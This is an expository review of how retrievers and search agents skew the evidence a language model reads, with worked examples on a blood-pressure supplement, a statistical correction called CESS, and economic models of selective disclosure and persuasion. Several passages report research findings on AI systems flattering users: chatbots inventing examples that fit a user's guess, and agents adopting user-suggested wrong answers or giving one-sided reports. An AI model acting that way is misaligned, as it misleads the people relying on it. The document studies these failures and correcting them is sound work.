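This bias matters when a model checks its memory against retrieved passages. The retriever and the model that writes the answer have often been trained on much the same text, so they are likely to favour the same answers. If both favour the answer that the supplement works, a passage supporting it may well reach the prompt even if the supplement doesn't work, so the passage's agreement with the model's memory is only weak confirmation. The connection is closer still with HyDE, which uses the model's own answer as the query. A passage that contradicts the model's memory deserves more attention, because it ranked highly despite the bias.

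*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses the extreme case, in which the evidence comes entirely from the hypothesis it is supposed to test. A person tells a chatbot what they think, and the chatbot makes up examples to fit. The examples leave beliefs unchanged on average across the hypotheses the person might have started with. But an individual who takes them for independent evidence becomes steadily more confident in whichever hypothesis they mentioned.

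In one experiment, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. When a chatbot gave further examples chosen to fit the person's current guess, 8.4 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent when it gave random sequences of even numbers. Retrieval is less dangerous than such a chatbot in one respect, because a search can return only what somebody has written. It can't find support for a false memory unless some page contains the same error.

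### Length, position and style

Retrievers also respond to features that have little to do with the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, compared pairs of documents that differed in one feature, using 250 questions for each comparison. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, put the key sentence first, repeated the name in the question or spelled it the same way. When a document that combined several of these features but lacked the answer was paired with one that contained it, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10 percent of the time. In one example, the question was who published a video game. The higher-scoring document repeated the game's title three times and mentioned its mixed reviews, but didn't name the publisher.

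Such a preference reduces a passage's evidential weight only if the feature is related to the claim, as brevity seems likely to be. Someone who thinks a supplement works can say so in one sentence, while someone reviewing mixed results from several trials needs more space and may not reach a conclusion until the end. If that is generally true, a retriever that favours short pages with an early answer will also favour pages that support the claim. Fayyaz and colleagues did not test this, because their questions had undisputed answers.

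Some of retrievers' preferences probably come from their training data. Supervised retrievers learn from documents that annotators have marked as relevant to particular queries, and annotators see only a small part of any collection. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) proposes that retrievers learn a "relevance prior" as a result, a tendency to treat some kinds of documents as relevant whatever the query.

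Researchers first deliberately created a prior that linked a string to relevance. They put "[X]" at the start of 90 percent of the relevant documents in a training set and 10 percent of the others. Retrievers trained on this set then ranked relevant documents lower if they lacked the string, even though it was no longer a useful clue in the test. BM25, which doesn't learn from annotators' judgments, did not show this bias.

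Valentini and colleagues studied retrievers in actual use. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a document's vector alone, without a query, whether annotators had marked the document as relevant. The classifier worked well on new documents from some collections but did barely better than chance on others. When they trained a separate classifier for each of three leading retrievers, the classifiers' scores correlated at about 0.5 to 0.7, which suggests that the retrievers had learned similar preferences.

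In most collections, relevant documents with low scores were harder to find, even when the team compared documents matched on length and other features. The pattern was weaker and less consistent for BM25. Valentini and colleagues caution that they have shown causation only in the experiment with "[X]".

High-scoring documents tended to be comprehensive, self-contained explanations, while low-scoring ones were more often fragments, practical instructions or, among web pages, commercial text. This result and the preference for short documents come from studies that measured different things, so they need not conflict. Fayyaz and colleagues held the answer fixed and varied the text around it, while Valentini and colleagues looked at what makes a document rank well across queries.

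For the supplement, a learned preference for encyclopedic prose could help by pushing sales pages down the ranking. It could also push a short report of a failed trial below a general overview that repeats the accepted view. Which effect is larger will depend on the subject, and the study measured only retrieval, not the answers a model would then write.

### Relevant passages without evidence

The ratios above apply to passages that assert something about the claim, but many passages that match a query well do not. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge whether passages already marked as relevant in several test collections contained evidence that helped answer the query. The share that did was 63.4 percent for a collection of scientific claims, 43.4 percent for one on COVID-19 and 18.6 percent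 for a general medical one. At 18.6 percent, about one in five relevant passages would help answer the query. The other four would have likelihood ratios near 1, so a reader who counts relevant passages as support would overestimate the evidence.

GPT-4.1 may have been too strict. In a separate sample, two people examined 14 passages that GPT-4.1 and two other models had all rejected, and found evidence supporting the answer in more than 70 percent of them. The true shares are probably higher, but it is unclear by how much.

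The choice of retriever can affect how much of the prompt is evidence. On the COVID-19 collection, passages that failed GPT-4.1's test accounted for 47.5 percent of Contriever's score on a standard measure of ranking quality, but 13.6 percent of SPLADE-v3's. On the other collections, the retrievers differed by at most about seven percentage points.

Removing passages without evidence need not bias what remains, if the filter treats pages for and against the claim alike. Ghosh and colleagues tried such a filter on 18 topics and compared it with removing similar passages at random. Coverage of the essential facts was about three percentage points higher with the filter when one language model graded the answers, but no higher when another graded the same answers.

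## How do a search agent's own queries and stopping point bias what it reads?

A research agent runs many searches and writes each query after reading what the earlier ones returned. Suppose an agent investigating the supplement opens a favourable trial first. The trial attributes the benefit to a plant compound, so the agent searches for that compound, finds two more favourable trials and stops. Four trials that found no effect don't mention the compound, so the agent doesn't see them. Its report correctly describes and cites all three favourable trials, but it is still one-sided.

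The agent's choices of what to search for, what to open and when to stop can add to any bias in the individual rankings.

### Early findings and later queries

*Search Shapes Conclusions* shows that early findings change later queries in Open Deep Research, a public agent. The researchers compared pairs of runs that shared a starting point and a first query. Documents supporting a claim were ranked first in one run, and opposing documents were ranked first in the other. The language model always gave the same response to the same input, so the queries could diverge only if the agent had read different documents. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 63.9 percent of the pairs.

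Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a small change in the order of search results can alter the answer. They gave ten models a search tool and a set of invented documents, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Listing the document with the wrong answer above the one with the right answer made nine of the models between 7.6 and 66 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer. When Xiao and Yu put all the evidence in the prompt instead, order had a detectable effect on only one model. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the searching agents also had only three tool calls to find and open documents.

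In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models with usable results. The failures came at different stages. Two versions of GPT-5.6 found evidence for the right answer much less often. Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often. The other three models opened it almost as often as they did without the suggestion, yet still gave more wrong answers. Collecting opposing evidence therefore doesn't always prevent errors. When Xiao and Yu told the agents to look for evidence against their leading answer, MiniMax M2.5 opened more of it and became 10.5 points less accurate.

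Models also tend to look for confirmation even when a user hasn't encouraged it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models play a version of the 2-4-6 game, in which they tried to discover a hidden rule by choosing sequences to test. The models mostly chose sequences that fitted their current guess. Prompting them to consider opposites or alternatives raised the share of rules they discovered from 42 to 56 percent.

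An early mistake does the most damage when a question can be searched in many directions. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, examined failed searches on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. About 78 percent had gone wrong before the agent found a reliable direction, compared with about 6 percent of failed searches on GAIA, a broader test of AI assistants. To address this, they had the agent generate up to five hypotheses, search each one separately and compare the evidence. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 46.7 to 60.0 percent. A majority vote among five ordinary searches reached 56.7 percent, so most of the gain may come from searching more than once.

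### The decision to stop

An agent that stops when its evidence looks sufficient will tend to stop sooner if the first few documents agree, even if the rest of the corpus doesn't. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAVEAT* that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable only if the first results are an unbiased sample. They tested shopping agents on a website with 2,112 products across 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 90 percent of runs when the site was neutral. When the site used ranking and other sales techniques to promote other products, the model never went past the first page and bought the best product in none of the 50 runs. A literature search isn't looking for a single best item, but a similar stopping rule could end it after one page of favourable trials.

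Many agents answer before they have sufficient evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scored agents on whether they answered only once the evidence was clear and sufficient. According to *DoGBench* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5 percent of those runs. Giving an agent permission to stop doesn't necessarily improve its timing. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), permission to answer without evidence made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but when it stopped did not depend on the evidence it had found.

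A longer search can also lead an agent away from the right answer when the literature leans one way. Sun and Guo (2026), in *When More Evidence Hurts*, tested an agent on 140 medical questions, using published abstracts that over-represent positive findings. The agent reached the right answer and then abandoned it on 7.9 percent of the questions with a limit of three search steps, and on 15.7 percent with a limit of 20. A rule that stopped the search when the agent's belief settled or the quality of its evidence seemed to decline reduced the rate to 6.4 percent, but Sun and Guo caution that a belief can settle on the wrong answer.

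### Why citation checks miss the problem

A common way to check a research report is to ask whether each cited source supports its claim. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepFact* that a checker has to look at the wider literature, because the source itself may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. This is hard even for specialists. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level experts a set of claims to check and hid among them some with known answers. The experts judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly.

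A research system can cite sources accurately and still give one-sided answers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) audited public research systems using 168 debate questions, many worded to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5 Deep Research had the most accurate citations, with 79.1 percent supporting the statements they accompanied, but 54.7 percent of its answers failed to include statements on both sides. Some of this imbalance may reflect a tendency to agree with the user, since the audit didn't separate the effect of the search from that of the writing.

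The reader of a one-sided report also can't see what is missing. In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents miss by having them search for the passages of a Wikipedia article after reading only its abstract. The best approach found 42.5 percent of the passages. Agents could help readers by reporting how much they had probably missed, and Kim and colleagues used test articles to turn models' guesses about this into ranges that contained the true share about 90 percent of the time. But a report can cover half of the evidence and still be balanced, so readers also need to know which side, if any, the missing evidence favors.

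### Estimating what the whole pool says

*Search Shapes Conclusions* treats the agent's reading as a biased sample from a candidate pool, a fixed list of documents available for a question. Each document has an evidence score between −1 and 1, depending on which side it supports and how strongly. The target is the average score of the whole pool. A selection-naive reader takes the plain average of the scores of the documents the agent opened.

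The proposed correction is called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool. Each time the agent opens a document, its actual score reveals how wrong the prediction was. CESS then uses these errors to correct the average prediction:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of [(score − prediction) / (N × p × s)].

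N is the number of documents in the pool, and K is the maximum number of rounds. The agent opens one document per round. For each opened document, p is the probability that the agent would select it in that round, given the search so far, and s is the probability that the search would last until that round. The system logs p and s as it runs.

Suppose the pool contains four trials of the supplement and the agent opens only one. It is five times as likely to open trial A as each of the others.

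| Trial | Score | Prediction | Error | Chance of being opened | Estimate if opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.125 | −0.40 |
| C | −1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.125 | −1.20 |
| D | −1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.125 | −1.20 |

The pool's true average is −0.25, so the trials on balance count against the supplement. Over many searches, the plain average would be 0.375, because the agent usually opens A. The average prediction is 0, so the estimate after opening A is 0.4/(4 × 0.625), or 0.16. The four possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly −0.25. Dividing by p, the probability of selection, corrects the bias by giving more weight to documents that the agent rarely opens. This average stays correct even if the predictions are poor, as long as the probabilities are correct and every document has some chance of selection.

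Now suppose the agent may open a second trial, but stops half the time after reading A. If it continues and opens C, again with a chance of 0.125, the second error contributes −0.6/(4 × 0.125 × 0.5), or −2.4. This is twice what it would be if the agent never stopped, because each search that continues also stands in for one that ended after A. Averaging the two rounds gives an estimate of −1.12.

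The lowest possible score is −1, so that estimate is impossible. The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far off when the agent opens an unlikely document. CESS therefore shrinks each estimate part of the way back towards the average prediction and keeps it between −1 and 1. In the one-document example, moving halfway back reduces the average error from 0.51 to 0.30. The estimates then average −0.125 instead of −0.25, so shrinkage reduces noise but brings back some bias.

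### How well the correction works

The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a benchmark built from systematic reviews. Their pools held 3,169 studies in total, about 16 per question. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searched for four rounds with the studies in three different orders: the original order, supporting evidence first, and opposing evidence first. The second test consisted of 216 runs of Open Deep Research on 36 disputed claims, and its main analysis used the first two documents from each run. In the table, error is the average distance from the pool's true average. Order sensitivity is the difference between the estimate with supporting evidence first and the estimate with opposing evidence first.

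| Method | Error, reviews | Order sensitivity, reviews | Error, public agent | Order sensitivity, public agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Unshrunk correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the reviews, CESS reduced error by 9.2 percent and order sensitivity by 39.4 percent compared with the plain average. For the public agent, it reduced them by 60.1 and 87.2 percent.

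The unshrunk correction did worse than the plain average on the reviews. The plain average was already fairly close to the target, so dividing by small probabilities apparently added more error from noise than it removed by reducing bias. With only four documents per search, the noise had little chance to average out.

The logged probabilities account for little of the public agent's large improvement. Predicting the scores without reading anything already reduced the error from 0.573 to 0.240, about 97 percent of the total improvement. Shrinkage also automatically lowers order sensitivity, because it moves the estimates towards a prediction that doesn't depend on the order.

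A separate test, with searches of up to ten rounds, measured what the selection probabilities contribute. Leaving them out of the calculation raised order sensitivity from 0.161 to 0.435 but barely changed the error. In the same test, a simpler method that moved the plain average three-quarters of the way towards the typical result on other questions had an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS. CESS also put the conclusion in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative) 52 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the plain average. The probabilities make the estimate much less dependent on document order, but there is only weak evidence that they make it more accurate.

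### Correcting an estimate and measuring an effect

If the correction works, comparing the corrected estimates from two searches won't show how much the ranking mattered. Both estimates should equal the pool's average, so their difference would be close to zero even if one ranking had led the agent to read only favourable trials and the other only unfavourable ones.

Researchers can measure a search policy's effect only by changing the policy and comparing what the agent reads. *Search Shapes Conclusions* did this in 4,800 further runs on review questions. Either the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and the search either stopped when the agent decided or continued for ten rounds. The effect of letting the agent choose documents was moderately repeatable across three runs of each question, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. The effect of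 letting the agent decide when to stop had a correlation of only about 0.10, so these runs can't reliably show which questions it affects most. Differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the effect of document choice, at 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models.

### Unreachable documents and unknown pools

If a document has no chance of selection, no number of searches will reveal its score, and dividing by its probability is impossible. The pool's average then has only an interval. Let u be the share of documents that the agent can't reach, and let m be the average score of the rest. The unreachable documents could all score −1 or all score 1, so the pool's average lies between

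(1 − u) × m − u and (1 − u) × m + u.

In the example, suppose the agent can never open trial D. The other three trials average 0 and u is 0.25, so the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.25. The true value is −0.25, at the lower end of the interval.

The interval can be too wide to be useful. In one simulation, the search picked documents by a fixed rule, so it could reach only 3.6 percent of the pool on average. The intervals contained the right answer in all 16,000 cases, but at that level of access they cover about 96 percent of the possible range. An agent that always opens the top result has the same problem. To avoid it, the researchers replaced the public agent's search tool with one that gave every document some chance of selection and recorded the probabilities.

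An auditor also needs a list of the documents in the pool, which nobody has for the open web. Even with a complete list, CESS estimates only the average of what those documents report. The tests weighted every document equally, so a small trial had as much influence as a large one, although the method allows other weights. If journals have not published a supplement's unfavourable trials, CESS could estimate the published average perfectly and still overstate how well the supplement works.

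## What can a reader learn from an author who wants to be believed?

The supplement's manufacturer gains if people believe the supplement lowers blood pressure, whether or not it does. How much a reader can learn from such an interested author depends on what the author can do. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the economic theory into two branches, one in which authors can withhold information but can't lie, and another in which they can say anything.

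A web page often mixes bare assertions with claims a reader can check. A seller can write "Our supplement works" whether or not it does, but if the page reports a trial with a registration number, a reader with access to the register can look it up. A language model that sees only the passages in its prompt may be unable to tell a real trial from an invented one, so whether a claim can be checked depends partly on the reader.

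### Authors who can say anything

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, it commits nobody to anything and it can't be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk from an author who knows more than the reader and whose interests differ from the reader's.

In the usual example, the author knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Here t can stand for how well the supplement works. The reader wants its estimate, a, to equal t. The author would like the estimate to be higher than t by an amount b, the author's bias. Each loses the square of the distance from its ideal:

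reader's loss = (a − t)²

author's loss = (a − t − b)².

Suppose b is 0.1. The author can't simply report t, because if the reader believed the report, the author would have a reason to add 0.1 to it. If the reader expected this and subtracted 0.1, the author would add 0.2, and so on without end.

Vaguer messages avoid the problem. Suppose the author says only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at x. The reader's best estimate is the middle of each range, which is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". An author whose t is exactly x must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise authors just to one side of the line would switch. That author's ideal estimate, x + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the reader's two estimates, which gives

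x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the line is at 0.3. The reader estimates 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An author at the line would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. "High" covers more than twice as much of the scale as "low", so praise from this author is less precise than criticism. The two messages still reduce the reader's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031.

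A smaller bias allows more detailed messages. At b = 0.05, three messages are possible, with dividing lines at 2/15 and 7/15. At b = 0.25, x falls to zero and no informative message is possible. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium the author reveals only which interval contains t. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands. Even when informative messages are possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the author's messages carry no information and the reader ignores them.

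Unlike this author, a manufacturer usually wants the reader to be as confident as possible that its supplement works, whatever the truth. If two messages were equally easy to send but one made the reader more confident, every manufacturer would send that one, including those whose supplements do nothing. The message would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the claims of the shop that calls every supplement effective.

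A fixed reliability r fails for the same reason. If readers give a certain kind of page a ratio of 4, authors with useless supplements will tend to write such pages, and the correct ratio will fall towards 1.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites several experimental studies in which human senders revealed more than equilibrium theory predicts, even when they would never deal with the receiver again. Real authors may also fear lawsuits or dislike lying. A manufacturer's bare assertion could therefore deserve a ratio somewhat above 1, but the reader needs some evidence that this author had a reason not to lie.

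A retrieved page fits the assumption that assertions are cheap, since publishing one costs almost nothing. It seldom fits the assumption that the reader knows the author's bias. The reader in the example could interpret "high" only because it knew that b was 0.1, and the same word from an author with b = 0.3 would tell it nothing. A passage in a prompt often doesn't show who wrote it, let alone who paid for it. (If some authors are honest and others aren't, an assertion keeps some weight, which depends on the mix.)

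### When silence is bad news

Authors who can't lie are in a weaker position than those who can, because readers can draw conclusions from what they leave out. Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, such authors reveal everything.

Suppose each manufacturer knows the quality of its supplement, a number between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and can either prove it or say nothing. At first the reader assumes that a silent manufacturer is average, at 0.5, so every manufacturer above 0.5 does better by publishing. Those that remain silent average 0.25, and once the reader realises this, the ones above 0.25 publish too. The average among the silent falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only the very worst manufacturer has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. The reader learns the quality of every supplement by assuming the worst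 about anyone who stays silent, even if no law requires disclosure.

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows a lower lifetime cost for one model. A buyer who reasoned like the reader above would ask why the chart covers lifetime cost and not, say, repairs.

Unravelling requires the reader to know that the evidence exists, notice that it is missing and be able to check whatever does appear. Publishing also has to be free. If it costs 0.1, manufacturers below 0.2 stay silent. The reader then values a silent manufacturer at 0.1 on average, which is also what a manufacturer at 0.2 would have left after paying to publish. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that if disastrously bad outcomes are common enough, readers infer something so bad from silence that even authors with bad news may prefer to pay and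 publish.

### Authors who may have nothing to report

Unravelling fails more seriously when the reader doesn't know whether an author has any evidence, because an author with bad results can stay silent and look like one who never ran a study. Dye analysed this case in 1985, and Jung and Kwon extended the analysis in 1988.

Take the same manufacturers, but let only half of them have tested their supplements, with no way for the others to prove that they haven't. Call T the quality below which a manufacturer with test results keeps them quiet. Silence now comes from the untested half, whose average quality is 0.5, and from tested manufacturers below T, whose average is T/2. The reader's estimate after silence is

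(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × T).

A manufacturer whose quality is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing it and being taken for this average, so the expression must equal T. This gives T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Tested manufacturers below 0.41 stay silent, and even a perfectly rational reader can't tell them from the untested ones. If publishing also costs 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.52, according to an equation in Bertomeu and colleagues' paper that combines the two obstacles.

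The same calculation with other shares of tested manufacturers gives these results, with publishing free again:

| Share of authors with evidence | They stay silent below | Share of silent authors who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

As evidence becomes more common, authors hide less of it, but a silent author is more likely to be hiding something.

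A search system that misses pages lets authors hide bad results by staying silent, even when every author has evidence. Suppose that every manufacturer has tested its supplement, but a search misses half of the relevant pages, regardless of their content. A reader who finds no page from a manufacturer can't tell whether the manufacturer didn't write one or the search missed it. The algebra is the same as before, with missed pages in place of untested supplements, so manufacturers below 0.41 again stay silent. An author can also disclose a bad result on a page that no likely query will match, so that hardly anyone who asks about the supplement will see it.

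Retrieval also weakens the argument in a more basic way, because a reader can treat silence as bad news only if they have a particular author in mind and notice that nothing came from them. A model with five passages in its prompt has no list of the people who could have written a sixth. Trial registers and similar sources are exceptions, because a reader can see that somebody ran a trial and that no result has appeared.

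Some authors publish bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in a sample of managers' earnings forecasts, which simpler models of disclosure would rule out. They attribute these to costs that differ between firms and that outsiders can't see. For example, staying silent may expose one firm to a lawsuit, while publishing may help another firm's competitors. An unfavourable result on a seller's page is therefore only weak evidence that the seller publishes everything.

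### Readers who don't notice what is missing

The calculations so far assume a reader who draws the right conclusion from silence. In 2005, Eyster and Rabin proposed a model called cursed equilibrium for people who underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. Applied to the manufacturers, it makes the reader's estimate a weighted average:

estimate after silence = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × true average of silent authors.

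The weight c is 0 for a reader who reasons correctly and 1 for a reader who learns nothing from silence. If all manufacturers have evidence and publishing is free, those whose quality is below c/(1 + c) stay silent. With c at 0, every manufacturer publishes, as in ordinary unravelling, and with c at 0.5, the worst third stay silent. With c at 1, the worst half stay silent, and the reader estimates their average quality at 0.5, when it is 0.25.

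A reader at c = 1 is selection-naive. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that such a reader can process the evidence very carefully. In its model, the reader averages the values it can see, which is exactly the right response under Bayes' rule if it believes that the choice of what to display has nothing to do with the truth or with what any of the evidence shows. The reader's only mistake is that belief, so telling it to read the displayed evidence more carefully wouldn't help.

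Experiments suggest that many people make some version of this mistake. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would respond, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. People who read web pages about supplements rarely get such feedback, since they seldom find out what a seller left off the page.

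Silence about one subject can also go unnoticed when an author is open about another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a laboratory experiment in which senders could disclose either one or two attributes. With two, they revealed more unfavourable information. Their stated beliefs explain why, since they expected receivers to be more suspicious about anything missing, particularly if they disclosed only one of the two. But receivers became no more suspicious. A manufacturer that reports its supplement's effect on blood pressure and says nothing about side effects may therefore arouse less suspicion than it expects.

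Most often on the web, an author has many findings and shows only a few, a situation neither of these experiments covers. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested it with senders who picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The design separates the effect of picking the best items from the effect of hiding evidence, and the results matched the main qualitative predictions of the theory.

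### Choosing among many results

Selective disclosure means reporting only true findings while choosing which ones to report. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) analyses an author who has many genuine results and can drop any of them before publishing. As Gao notes, it is easier to verify that published data are real than that they are complete.

Suppose that exactly 60 percent of a company's trials are favourable if its supplement works, and exactly 30 percent if it doesn't. The company has run either 50 trials or 100, and the reader doesn't know which. The four possible companies in the table are equally common.

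| Supplement | Trials run | Favourable and unfavourable results | What the company publishes | Reader's probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 100 | 60 and 40 | Everything | 1 |
| Works | 50 | 30 and 20 | Everything | 0.5 |
| Doesn't work | 100 | 30 and 70 | 30 and 20 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't work | 50 | 15 and 35 | Everything | 0 |

The company with a useless supplement and 100 trials drops 50 of its failures. The remaining trials look exactly like the full record of a company with a working supplement and 50 trials. A reader who sees 30 favourable trials and 20 unfavourable ones, and doesn't account for this selection, would calculate odds of nearly 15,000 to 1 that the supplement works, when the correct odds are even.

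Gao's general results follow the same pattern. Being able to drop results helps authors with bad products and plenty of data. It hurts authors with good products and little data, because they publish everything and readers still suspect them. An author with a bad product can imitate one with a good product only if they have enough of the results that good products produce much more often than bad ones. In the example, the useless supplement has only 30 favourable trials, so its maker can't imitate the company with 60.

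If the reader knows how many trials the company ran, the imitation fails and the reader can infer the truth, as in ordinary unravelling. The less certain the reader is about the number, the more room authors have to imitate one another. For most web pages, the reader has no idea what the number is. Looking for signs of balance doesn't help, since the company in the example published 20 of its own failures.

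Reliability weighting can't detect the problem either. Every trial either company publishes is real, so a fact-checker who examined their statements one at a time would give both a perfect score. The score would accurately measure how often their statements are true, but it wouldn't account for the 50 trials that one company left out.

The selection can become more severe as evidence passes from one author to another. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a long chain of people. Each sees one new finding, may also receive findings that the previous person passed on, and decides which to pass to the next. Nobody can invent a finding, but everybody wants the next person to be as confident as possible. In one example, parents tell their children stories about hard work paying off, some from their own lives and some they heard from their own parents.

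Antić and Pei show that as messages become almost certain to get through, people pass on only the most favourable kind of finding. In Dye's model, by contrast, authors hide less when they are more likely to have evidence. The results differ because an author who discloses in Dye's model has nothing left to hide, while in the chain, somebody may have dropped unfavourable findings before each favourable one that arrives. Such omissions are more likely if the supplement doesn't work.

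Some invented numbers make the effect visible. Suppose that a strong result has a probability of 0.2 if the supplement works and 0.05 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. A mild result has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.25, a ratio of 1.6. All other results are unfavourable, and people drop them. A favourable result of either kind then has a probability of 0.6 if the supplement works and 0.3 if it doesn't. To allow for the results that people may have dropped along the way, the reader has to multiply the ratio of each favourable result by

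(1 − d + 0.3d) / (1 − d + 0.6d),

where d is the chance that a message gets through. When d is 0.5, a mild result still has a ratio of 1.3 after this correction, so people pass it on. When d is 0.9, its ratio is 0.93. Passing it on would make the next person less confident, so people keep mild results to themselves and send only the strong ones.

The chain resembles marketing pages that draw on other marketing pages, where several authors may have relayed a finding before it reaches the corpus. It is a poor model of pages by independent reviewers, who don't all want readers to believe the same thing. Authors with opposing interests have a reason to publish findings that the chain leaves out.

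### Choosing which study to run

An author can influence a reader without lying or hiding anything, by choosing what kind of evidence to produce. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

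The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 percent of defendants if an investigation always reveals who is guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability exactly 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people, half of them innocent.

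The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it, and she reasons correctly. The probability she assigns to guilt is 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and zero in the rest, which averages to the 0.3 she started with. But her verdict is right in only 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

The supplement's manufacturer could similarly run a lenient trial that a working supplement always passes and a useless one passes 3 times in 7. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3, which is weak evidence but enough to raise a reader's probability that the supplement works from 0.3 to 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their theory to the studies that a lobbying group might fund to influence a politician, and to the free trials that sellers offer customers.

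The prosecutor gains because the judge must either convict or acquit. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, no investigation could raise the average fine, since her probabilities would still average 0.3. This suggests that interested authors have more to gain by influencing a model that answers "yes, it works" as soon as the probability reaches 0.5 than one that reports the probability. Some of the advantage of reporting it is lost if users then apply their own threshold.

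The model assumes that the judge sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that the prosecutor can't conceal the outcome. Both assumptions are hard for a web page to meet. A clinical trial that a company registers in advance and has to report comes fairly close, but the company may run further trials and keep the results to itself. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) reports that only 40.9 percent of a set of trials legally required to report results in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year deadline. It also cites Merck, which delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

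Dai and colleagues analyze an author who first runs a public study and may then run others in private. In one of their examples, the reader has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the author. The reader could be a doctor who prescribes a drug never, sometimes or routinely. The doctor prescribes it sometimes if the probability that it works is at least 1/3, and routinely if that probability is above 2/3.

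Suppose the public trial leaves the probability at 1/2. A company that can run a decisive trial in private will do so, and publish only a favourable result. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the drug works, and if the drug doesn't work it stays silent and hopes to keep its 2. But a doctor who understands this will lower her estimate when no second trial appears. If half of all companies can run such a trial, her estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because half of the companies whose drugs work would have published. Companies that can't run a second trial lose the same trust, even though they have hidden nothing.

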